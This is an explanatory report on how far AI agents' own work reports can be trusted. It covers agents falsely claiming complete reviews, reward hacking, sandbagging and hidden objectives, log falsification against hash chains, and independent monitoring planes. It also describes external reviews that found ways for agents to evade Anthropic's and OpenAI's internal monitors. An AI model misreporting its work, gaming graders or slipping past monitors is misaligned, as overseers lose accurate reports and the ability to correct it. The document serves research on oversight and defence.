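Grok 4.6's results show why omissions need a separate column from false claims. It had by far the lowest rate of explicit false claims, but only a quarter of its reports on incomplete reviews disclosed that they were incomplete, because most did not mention coverage at all. A developer that published only the rate of false claims could make such a model look honest.

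The ranking of models deserves caution. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, so their results reflect both the model and the harness. Smyth and colleagues also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. The overall rates are therefore evidence that models from different developers overclaim, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

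The false claims hid missed defects. Each set of files contained planted defects, such as a payment service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that some of the work still needed review.

### Why agents overstate their work

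The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. A grader scores the model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. If the grader reads the closing message but never checks the work, "all tests pass" earns the same score whether or not the tests ran. Harder tasks take more effort to complete, but no more effort to report as complete. Tang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues both suggest this explanation, but neither study tested it.

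An experiment in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) shows that the mechanism can work. OpenAI trained a model to write letters whose sentences had to contain exact numbers of words, using a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to misreport its own work by writing the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. Its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The experiment doesn't establish that the same process caused the false reports in SWE-chat, where the work was longer and the training is unknown.

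According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, gave misleading reports in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. Nobody has run the same models without the change, so it may have helped, but it evidently did not solve the problem.

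A second proposed cause is compression. An agent that turns 59 actions into four claims has to drop most of what happened, and qualifications such as "on the old version" are easy to lose. The drift towards abandoned plans is consistent with this, because a plan offers a ready-made outline for a summary. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich leave the cause open, and none of the studies here tests compression directly. Forgetting a few files at the end of a long job can't be the whole explanation, because in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

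A main agent may also report false claims from sub-agents if it passes on their results without checking them. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on results unchecked. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found that both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

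Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring sub-agents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest. Requiring sub-agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 in 600 runs, and the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. This could be because main agents relayed sub-agents' claims without checking them, or because the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help differed from the rest. Distinguishing these explanations would require planting a false claim in a sub-agent's report and checking whether the main agent repeats it.

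### What self-reports can add

Despite these failures, self-reports have advantages. They require one extra output, whereas an independent record requires another party and another system. Self-reports can also include information that no payment gateway or authorisation server stores, such as which instruction the agent prioritised or which part of a task it found ambiguous. Developers can train models to report more honestly, and two methods have produced encouraging results.

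Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave both the original and the trained model longer tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the agent booked flights for visitors while secretly choosing a single, more expensive airline. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 across four tasks. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely reported one at most 1% of the time.

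Strikingly, practice in admitting wrong answers to school-level questions carried over to admitting hidden objectives. But the test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because Li and colleagues wrote each hidden objective into the model's instructions. The model therefore had a text to report, and an investigator could have read the same text in the harness's log. An objective acquired in training would not appear in any log, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could report one. The model also pursued its hidden objectives as successfully after this practice as before.

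In OpenAI's confessions method, a model first gives its answer and then produces a second output that lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps its reward for the answer and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

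*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to cheat the grader of its work should not simply learn to cheat the grader of its confessions too. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 10% of the time and a trick fools the grader 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. A false confession might also fool its grader 50% of the time, but an honest one is easy to write and verify, because the model only has to point to the trick. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, training will favour honesty.

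The experiment on sentence lengths supports this argument. OpenAI used the same weak grader for the confessions, and as the model learned to cheat in its answers, it became more likely to confess. By the end it confessed to nearly all its failures.

OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that confessions missed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

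Most of the missed cases occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or when there was no sign that the model had noticed its mistake. This limits how much confessions can help with ordinary work reports. For example, an agent that uploads its work to the wrong repository and never checks the destination won't confess the error because it hasn't detected it.

Barak and colleagues report further limits. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a rule about high scores. A log can't supply that motive either. A model may also answer the form's questions honestly but never mention a problem that the form doesn't ask about. A monitor given the confession in place of the model's reasoning often did worse, though confessions improved detection in some cases. OpenAI ran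 all these tests on its own models and calls the method a proof of concept.

### Comparing the report with the log

Another approach is to let the agent write its report freely and have software check it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* introduces FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log of the work that preceded it. Instructions based on the 339 admitted errors direct it to common problems, such as a test result that belongs to a different version of the code.

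The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of their sampled reports. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%. The same model scored 80.42% when given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

The average slightly overstates the detector's performance, because most claims were faithful and those are easier to classify. The published percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 of them, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. The simple request caught only about 290 and raised nearly 80 false alarms. FaithDetector is therefore a large improvement and good enough to help a reviewer decide what to read, but a report can contain several claims, and even a single missed error may be important.

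The test left out claims that the human annotators could not resolve, which are the ones a reviewer would most want help with. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators and the detector may also share blind spots.

More basically, the detector is only as reliable as the log. After the duplicated kettle refund, for example, a detector that used only the harness's log would accept the agent's incorrect claim that it had paid £40 once. An altered log, or one that left out a whole class of actions, would cause the same kind of error.

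### What a self-report is good for

Investigators can use an agent's self-report to decide which orders, files or tests to check first, and a well-written report makes this quick. For example, a refund agent could write, "The gateway accepted a £40 refund for order 5512 at 14:05. I have not confirmed that the bank credited it." A checker can use the order number to find the refund, and the second sentence keeps the customer from mistaking an accepted refund for a completed one.

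An agent's admission of failure deserves more weight than its claim of success, since an agent trained to please its graders usually has little to gain from admitting failure. Admissions still need checking, because a model may agree with an insistent user who is wrong. In SWE-chat, 56 of 395 disputed claims that agents had admitted or corrected could not be settled from the records. When an agent admits a violation, the operator should open an incident record and then look for evidence of the violation, such as a payment or a missing grant.

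An agent's report that it complied can't support an auditable claim, because the agent can write "I stayed within the refund limit" whether or not it did. A denial is equally weak evidence. The untrained GPT-4.1, for example, denied every hidden objective it had.

Operators also can't check only the work in which an agent admits a problem. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews, so following up only the admissions would have missed the other 622. The shop should therefore investigate every admission and check a random sample of the conversations in which its agent reported no problem.

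## Independent monitoring planes

The shop can compare its agent's closing message with the harness's log. But if the harness left a refund out of that log, the message and the log could agree and both be wrong. To find the missing refund, the shop needs a separate record of the same events, kept by a party outside the harness. The payment gateway already keeps one for refunds. For much of what agents do, no outside company keeps such a record, so the operator has to set one up.

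### What "plane" means

The word "plane" comes from computer networking. Engineers call the layer of a router that forwards packets of data the data plane, and the layer that chooses their routes the control plane. They separate the two so that a problem in one does less damage to the other. Many networks also have a separate management connection, so staff can still reach a router when its ordinary links fail.

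A monitoring plane applies the same idea to agents. The agent and harness work in one layer, and the components that observe and record them sit in another. Four tests show whether the separation is real:

- Separate credentials: no password, key or token that the agent or harness holds gives control over the monitoring components.
- Separate storage: the record sits on systems that the agent and harness do not control.
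- Unavoidable observation points: the components watch places that every relevant action has to pass, such as the only connection to the payment gateway.
- No power to edit: neither the agent nor the harness can change or delete an entry.

No standard defines "independent monitoring plane" for AI agents. A vendor could use the term for a dashboard that displays the harness's own log, so a buyer should ask about the four tests and ignore the label.

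The test on observation points is the easiest to fail without noticing. Suppose the harness sends a copy of each log entry to an outside storage company that has its own passwords and never lets customers edit anything. This arrangement passes the other three tests but fails this one, because the company receives only what the harness sends. If the harness omits an event or records it wrongly, the stored copy has the same error.

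### Why the operator's own log cannot prove full compliance

A log that omits a violation looks the same as a log from a month without that violation, as the example of the unlogged email showed. Zhao extends this to any claim that every action complied. If one more improper refund could have occurred in March without changing the independent records, no sound check can return "supported" for the claim that every action that month complied.

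Recording more detail in each log entry does not help detect missing entries. Even an honest operator can unknowingly publish an incomplete log if a faulty harness fails to record a refund.

The proof shows only that the log cannot establish the absence of violations for someone who does not already trust it. A buyer who trusts the operator may still reasonably find the log persuasive. Zhao also allows that other evidence could rule out unrecorded violations. Operators most often offer cryptographic protection of the log for this purpose.

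### What hash chains and signatures protect

To chain a log, software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each new entry together with the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Suppose the harness logs refunds of £40, £25 and £60. The first hash covers the £40 entry, the second covers the first hash and the £25 entry, and the third covers the second hash and the £60 entry. If somebody later changes £25 to £15, the second hash no longer matches its entry. If they recompute the second hash, the third no longer matches. A checker who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

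Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash, and produce a chain that looks valid. The operator can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outside party. A rewritten chain would not contain the hash that the outside party holds.

A digital signature adds evidence about who wrote an entry. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly that entry. If the harness holds the key, the signature shows that the harness wrote the entry, which is seldom in dispute.

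These checks cover an entry only after software writes it. If the agent also pays an £80 refund that the harness never logs, the chain still links the three logged entries, every signature is valid, and the outsider's checkpoint matches. An invented entry passes the same checks, because the chain protects whatever the harness wrote.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) rank these protections by the tampering they expose. An ordinary log kept by the agent's provider prevents the agent from rewriting its own history. Signatures and outside checkpoints also expose changes that the operator or provider makes later. Attested execution, in which special hardware certifies which program ran, makes it harder for the provider to invent an entry before signing it. None of these helps if an attacker compromises the certifying hardware. Attestation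 proves only which code and settings ran, so a harness with a logging fault would still pass.

### Hearsay: false records and the people who read them

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on real agent software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of what it did is not proof. The paper first appeared in September 2026, and a later version adds more runs.

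The researchers began with the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None of the frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three do, and one of these includes a checksum that the framework computes itself.

Language models read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People re-checked parts of a wider audit, but not this property. The survey can't show what operators add around a framework, and it leaves out Claude Code, whose source is not public.

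The next experiment tested whether a hash chain ensures that a log is accurate. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log that aider, a coding harness, keeps of its own work, then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate record kept outside the harness exposed the falsification each time.

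The researchers tested whether a careful reader could do better than a hash chain at detecting altered records. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, then removed, rewrote or invented one entry in a copy of each of 115 records. Three AI models and a panel of 20 people judged whether each record had been altered. Three panel members read each copy, and the majority decided the panel's verdict.

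| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine records as false. If one record in a hundred were false, only about 2% of the records Gemini flagged would actually be false, compared with about 9% for Sonnet.

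The researchers kept fixing their alteration script until a model shown the original and the altered copy side by side could not reliably tell which was which. A second model did slightly better than chance, at 61%. Cruder alterations would presumably be easier to spot.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, respectively. The invented sentence was easier to notice, and Sonnet flagged it all 14 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. A reader with no reason for suspicion may therefore pass on a false entry.

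When the models could read the record of a run, they named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. However, they overstated how well their answers were supported. When asked whether the passages they cited rested on anything beyond the agent's own words, the models claimed such support for 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations than a mechanical check found. A convincing explanation of a run is therefore poor evidence that the record of the run is sound.

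### Hearsay: adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues then built a second logger. It stored every request and reply that passed between the harness and the model, and it recorded each program that started and each file that changed on the computer where the agent worked. Software then compared these logs with the harness's record.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running anything. They then made 84 new runs with three harnesses and a model from a third company, and altered copies of 66 of the records. Reading one record at a time, the software reported 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also flagged every genuine record that the researchers paired with the wrong run's ledger, so the lack of false alarms was not simply due to lenient rules.

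An earlier test shows why the order matters. The software found 109 of 115 alterations in records from all five harnesses, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so a ledger of the model's traffic does not contain it. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had written some of those exemptions after reading the records. That result is therefore weaker evidence than the later test's zero false alarms.

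Zero false alarms on 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. For a shop with 20,000 conversations a month, that could mean up to about 700 false alarms a month.

The 64 of 66 also can't be compared directly with the table of readers, because the table covers different records. On the readers' 115 records, the software found 98 alterations, but it had the advantage of access to the originals.

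The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass, in two rounds of 50. All 65 entries with newly written text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and the original rules accepted every one. After the first round, the researchers changed one line of the rules. The repaired rules caught all 50 entries in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness. An operator should expect to repeat this kind of test whenever the rules change.

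All five harnesses did coding work, no task ran for more than seven minutes, and one research team ran the whole system. How well the method would work on a refund agent or on an agent that runs for days is still unknown.

### Gaps that nobody planted

The most practical finding was that even records the researchers had not touched could be missing tool calls. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, or a call with an invalid input, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for another, without saving the rejected reply or the rejection. In the runs with the third company's model, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

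Those records contained nothing false and showed no sign of a gap. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage, but a safety report should count blocked attempts, and a count based on those records would miss all of these. A monitor that read only SWE-agent's log could not flag them either.

The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records from all the experiments would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's. In the strictest test, the comparison software reported missing calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. It seems to have missed four, since 19 SWE-agent records in that set lacked calls.

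These runs also show the limit of attested execution. SWE-agent ran exactly as its makers had released it, so a certificate confirming this would have been accurate, but the records would still have been incomplete.

### Where to observe an agent

A second recorder can log only what passes the point it monitors. Dai and colleagues showed this in 14 runs by changing any failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's record. In the 11 runs that had a failing result to change, the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the operating system had logged the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. This revealed the change in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

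| Observation point | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Every request and reply, including replies that the harness discards | What the tools really did; the last tool result of a run |
| Tool gateway | Each tool call that passes through it, with inputs and result | Anything the agent does by running its own code |
| Authorisation server | Which grants it issued or refused, and when | Whether the action took place; actions that need no grant |
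| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, exit codes | What the changes mean; effects on other companies' systems |
| Network exit | Destination, time and amount of data | Everything inside the network; encrypted content, unless the exit can decrypt it |
| The other party's own records | What arrived, such as a payment | Failed attempts; which agent or person used a shared account |

The right monitoring plane depends on the claim. The payment gateway's records suit a claim about refunds, while a claim that an agent never changed files outside its project needs the operating system's records. A claim that no customer data left the company is harder to check, because records from the network exit can show that the agent sent 2 megabytes to an unknown address, but someone must inspect the content to tell whether it was customer records.

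### Comparing two records in both directions

Reconciliation means matching two records of the same events, entry by entry. Suppose the shop reconciles one afternoon's refunds, and both logs list four refunds totalling £160. Comparing the counts and totals shows no discrepancy.

| Order | Harness's log | Payment gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6101 | £40 | £40 | Match |
| 6102 | £25 | £25 | Match |
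| 6103 | £60 | £45 | Amounts differ |
| 6104 | £35 | No entry | Only the harness logged it |
| 6105 | No entry | £50 | Only the gateway logged it |

The checker first looks for each of the gateway's four payments in the harness's log. This reveals the £50 refund that the harness never logged and the wrong amount for order 6103. It misses the problem with order 6104 because the gateway has no entry for that order. The checker therefore also looks for each of the log's entries in the gateway's records, and finds that the gateway never sent a £35 refund for order 6104, although the agent may have told the customer it was on its way.

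These mismatches do not yet show what went wrong. The £35 refund may be waiting in a queue and appear in tomorrow's list. An employee may have paid the £50 through the same account. The checker needs another record for each, such as the queue for the refund and the list of programs that connected to the gateway for the payment.

The shop should also write the matching rules before anyone reads the logs. Each entry should match at most one entry in the other log. Otherwise, both £40 payments for the broken kettle would match the single line in the harness's log, and the comparison would miss the duplicate.

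If every entry matched, the comparison would give the shop good evidence about refunds that pass through the payment gateway, but none about store credit that the agent issued in the shop's own database.

### Actions that bypass the record or follow the rules

Store credit is a mild example of an action that doesn't pass through a gateway. An agent that can run code can change a file without calling a file-editing tool. Agents can also leave messages for each other on a shared system, as OpenAI's agents did on an internal package server before the attack on Hugging Face.

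An operator can try to close every route that bypasses the observation point. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 strictest runs to an isolated network whose only exit was the logging software, and no other outside connection succeeded. But OpenAI's test environments were also supposed to be isolated, so the operator needs evidence that nothing bypasses the observation point and should test this again after adding a tool or a permission. Comparing the system before and after a run can reveal changes that no log recorded, though it won't show data that the agent only read.

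A complete record may also show nothing wrong because every action was permitted. Suppose a customer persuades the refund agent to look up their former partner's new address. The agent is allowed to look up orders, so a second writer would confirm only that it made a permitted lookup.

The shop could solve part of this problem with a narrower rule, such as "the agent may open only the order under discussion". The lookup would then break a rule that a program can check. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in a benchmark of 210 tasks. For each task, they define which tools and records the agents need, and add plausible ones that the agents may not use. They collect evidence where the agents cannot alter it, from tool calls, data access, messages between agents, and snapshots before and after the run. This lets them detect a run that produced the right answer but opened a forbidden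 file. Most of the violations they found involved access to data or information passed between agents. The benchmark runs on simulated services, and its designers know what each task requires. A shop, however, can't list in advance every record that an honest complaint will need.

Rules of this kind still don't show why an agent acted. An investigator might rerun the decision under changed conditions, such as other permissions, to see whether the agent behaves differently. A rerun needs a detailed record of the original situation, and none of the existing traces that Solozobov scored met the requirements.

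### When the operator runs both planes

The four tests keep the agent and harness away from the record, but not the operator. In a small organization, one administrator may hold every password. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator, because whoever owns the ledger's database could remove its protections and rewrite the ledger.

A separate plane is still useful here because it can reveal a faulty harness or a misbehaving agent to the operator's own staff. A merchant or regulator who distrusts the operator needs more than that. Checkpointing the ledger with an outside party exposes later rewriting, but the operator could still keep a dishonest ledger from the start.

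The best remedy is a copy that the operator cannot change. For the 84 strictest runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls to the model. Every copy was identical to the ledger, and the comparison software produced the same findings from either. A shop that buys its model from another company could ask for the same copies, if the provider keeps them and will release them. They would cover the model's traffic but not what the agent did on the shop's servers.

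A developer that runs its own model internally can't use this remedy, because the provider and the operator are the same company. For internal agents, a copy outside the operator's control exists only if the developer lets an outside party keep one, or if an agent's actions reach somebody else's systems.

### An intact record of only part of the events

A record can be accurate, signed and tamper-proof and still mislead readers about how much it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Its software visited 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of what it read at each, so that it could later tell whether a page had changed, but it read no more than the first 8,388,608 bytes of each response.

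For 74 addresses, the software had read exactly that many bytes, which suggests it had cut the page short. For another eight, it had cut off compressed data that expanded past the limit. The company excluded all 82 because the software might have read them only in part. Each hash was correct for what the software had read, and no signature or checkpoint would have revealed a problem. If a page changed only beyond the cut-off point, its hash would stay the same and a reader would conclude that the page had not changed.

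The figures are Certisyn's own and concern web pages, not agents. But the same fault could easily affect an agent's record. If the logging software stores only the first part of a long tool result, the record will be genuine, but a monitor will miss the rest.

The remedy that Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt from Certisyn is a declared scope, a statement attached to each record that a conclusion depends on. It has three parts, shown here for the shop's March refunds:

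| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | Yes; the refund service read the gateway's list to the end |
| What was the population? | All refunds paid from the agent's account, 1 to 31 March |
| What was left out, and why? | Store credit, because it does not pass through the gateway |

If a record has no declared scope, a checker may draw conclusions only about the part that the software observed. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat scope separately from their ranking of protections against tampering, because a record's completeness does not determine whether it can be forged. The declared scope can also be wrong, so somebody has to check it, for example by sending a very long test document through the agent and checking whether the document's last line appears in the record.

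### Privacy, cost and a new target

A second record often duplicates sensitive data. A ledger of the refund agent's model traffic would contain every customer's complaint, address and order history. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger evidence means keeping more data for longer, and suggest protecting only the records that conclusions depend on. Zhao advises the second writer to store only the fields that the decision rule needs, and to limit access and retention.

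To check a claim about refund limits, the shop would need to record only the order number, amount, time and agent. But this short record could not show that the agent had misled a customer, and it would be of little use after an unforeseen incident. The shop could keep the full text of messages for 90 days and the short record for several years. If the chain contains only a hash of each message, the shop can delete the message without breaking the chain.

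The technical overhead looks modest. Dai and colleagues' ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The core software is about 230 lines long, and each log format needs another 15 to 26 lines of rules. Upkeep will probably be a larger burden, since an update to the harness can change its log format and staff have to investigate every mismatch.

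The second record also gives attackers a new target, because it gathers the activity of many agents in one place and because software between the harness and the model could alter messages as well as store them. The credentials need particular care. In Dai and colleagues' early runs, the harness inherited a database credential that would have let it add entries to the ledger. No harness used it, and the strictest runs had separate credentials.

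The operator also has to decide what the agent should do when the monitoring plane fails. Stopping the agent makes customers wait, but letting it continue leaves no independent record of what it did. The shop might reasonably halt refunds but let the agent keep answering questions about opening hours, and log the monitoring gap as a policy exception.

Not every agent needs a full ledger. The shop can start with the payment gateway's list, which already exists and contains no complaints or conversations, and reconcile it with the harness's log every night. A full ledger is worth the greater expense for an agent that runs code or can open the whole customer database, because no outside company records those actions.

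## Developers' self-assessments and outside assessors

When a developer runs agents inside its own company, it usually holds all the records of what they did, so outsiders depend on its account of how safely the agents work. That account is a self-assessment, a safety judgement that an agent, its operator or its developer makes about itself. For most of the products in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, the developer publishes no self-assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than most, so critics can examine their self-assessments in detail, while companies that publish nothing avoid that scrutiny.

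### The case against taking a developer's word

The argument against relying on self-assessments has four premises:

1. The developer gains from a favourable result.
2. It chooses what to assess.
3. Its assessors and tools share blind spots with the system they assess.
4. It controls the evidence.

If all four hold, a developer could reach a favourable verdict whether or not its agents were safe. The verdict therefore can't establish that the agents are safe for a reader who doesn't already trust the company. This could happen without anyone lying, and the argument doesn't prove that any particular assessment is wrong.

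Developers have an incentive to assess their own agents favourably, because a favourable assessment helps them release a model on time and an unfavourable one can delay it. They also have a reason to be accurate, since a company that vouches for a dangerous agent will look much worse once the agent does harm, and incidents are expensive. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This pressure to be accurate weakens when harm takes a long time to surface or is hard to trace to a company. The release date is also close and certain, while a scandal may never come. Self-interest probably has the most influence on close calls, such as whether a flagged transcript was a violation or whether a weakness is serious enough to delay a launch. If twenty close calls all go the company's way, the report will be too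 favourable even if it contains no false statements.

The choice of scope matters because a sound assessment of the wrong activity misses the danger. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so even a perfect review of the monitor would have given no warning. Insiders know the systems best, including which ones changed last week and which ones worry the engineers, while an outsider may need days just to find the logs. That is a good reason for insiders to propose the scope, but not for them to make the final decision. If outsiders can add items to the proposed scope, they still benefit from everything the insiders know.

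The people who build a monitor often write its tests, so neither will cover an attack they never thought of. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, the two may fail on the same inputs. A developer could reduce these problems without admitting outsiders by setting up a second internal team or buying a monitor from a competitor. But the second team would learn the system from the first, and would probably inherit its beliefs about which activity the monitor reads.

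Developers' control of the evidence is the most serious problem, because a reader with access to the records could detect a narrow scope or a generous judgement. Developers do publish bad findings. Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring pipeline had failed to alert a researcher to two mass deletions, and OpenAI published six cases of misalignment in September. Such admissions deserve more trust than favourable claims, because the company had a reason to keep quiet, but readers can't judge how much remains unpublished. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, the state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, and the six published cases are not enough to tell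 whether it is fair.

A critic could accept all four premises and still object that outside assessors are no better, because the companies they assess often pay them. Payment does give assessors a reason to please the company. Whether they still find problems is partly an empirical question, and some evidence appeared in 2026.

### What outsiders found when developers let them in

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, attacking them to find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One could make Anthropic's systems misclassify agents' traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to read it. METR called this fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific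 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's engineers had that knowledge but missed the fault, and METR would probably have missed it too if it had worked from outside the company.

A second review took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, set out to estimate how much of the company's agent activity the monitoring covered and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

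External evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one could have kept many of an agent's actions from reaching the monitor, and another could have let coding agents exceed their security limits. The exercise examined what agents could do, so these findings are not evidence that any agent had done it.

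The reviewers' coverage estimate may be the most useful result for readers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* puts it at 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, so 6% to 25% of that traffic was not eligible for monitoring. OpenAI's own figure for the gap, less than 0.1%, seems to cover only standard internal deployments, so it doesn't outright contradict the estimate. But anyone who applied OpenAI's figure to its most capable agents would have expected a gap at least 60 times smaller than the reviewers estimated.

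OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Rein and Kaufman had not checked this, so the claim is itself a self-assessment. Their results describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and their public account appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack. That investigation is easy to confuse with the monitoring review because both took place at OpenAI in the same summer, and the review started the day OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the attack.

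| | Pilot at Anthropic | Monitoring review at OpenAI | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | One from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Three weeks | Three weeks | Six days |
| Question | Where are the weaknesses in part of the monitoring and security systems? | How much agent activity does the monitoring cover, and could agents defeat it? | What did the agents do in one attack, and why? |
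| Main limit | One person and a narrow scope | Two people; fixes not checked | No way to query the model involved or to see infrastructure data directly |
| What the public got | A report with some redactions | A broad summary of a 61-page report | A report from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The monitoring review had the tightest terms on publication. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and that the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. If the summary doesn't mention a topic, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing or OpenAI removed what they found. It would have helped a great deal to include a sentence like one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta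 and OpenAI. That report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

The pilot at Anthropic took about three weeks of one person's time, and the review at OpenAI took about six. People who find several faults that quickly have probably missed some, but two exercises this small can't show how many.

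### Grading an assessor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose rating an auditor's independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3. Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, which they think is too crude for AI agents.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the assessor? | The people responsible for the agent review themselves | Someone other than the developer appoints and pays the assessor, who has an enforceable right of access |
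| Which components does the assessor share with the agent? | Both run on the same model | None; for example, a person repeats the check |
| Who could alter the evidence? | The agent, because its own account is the only evidence | Nobody, unless they defeat the hardware that certifies how software made the record |

A second team under the same managers gets an intermediate score of 1 for control, and an outside organisation that the developer pays gets 2. Logs that the agent's provider controls score 1 for evidence.

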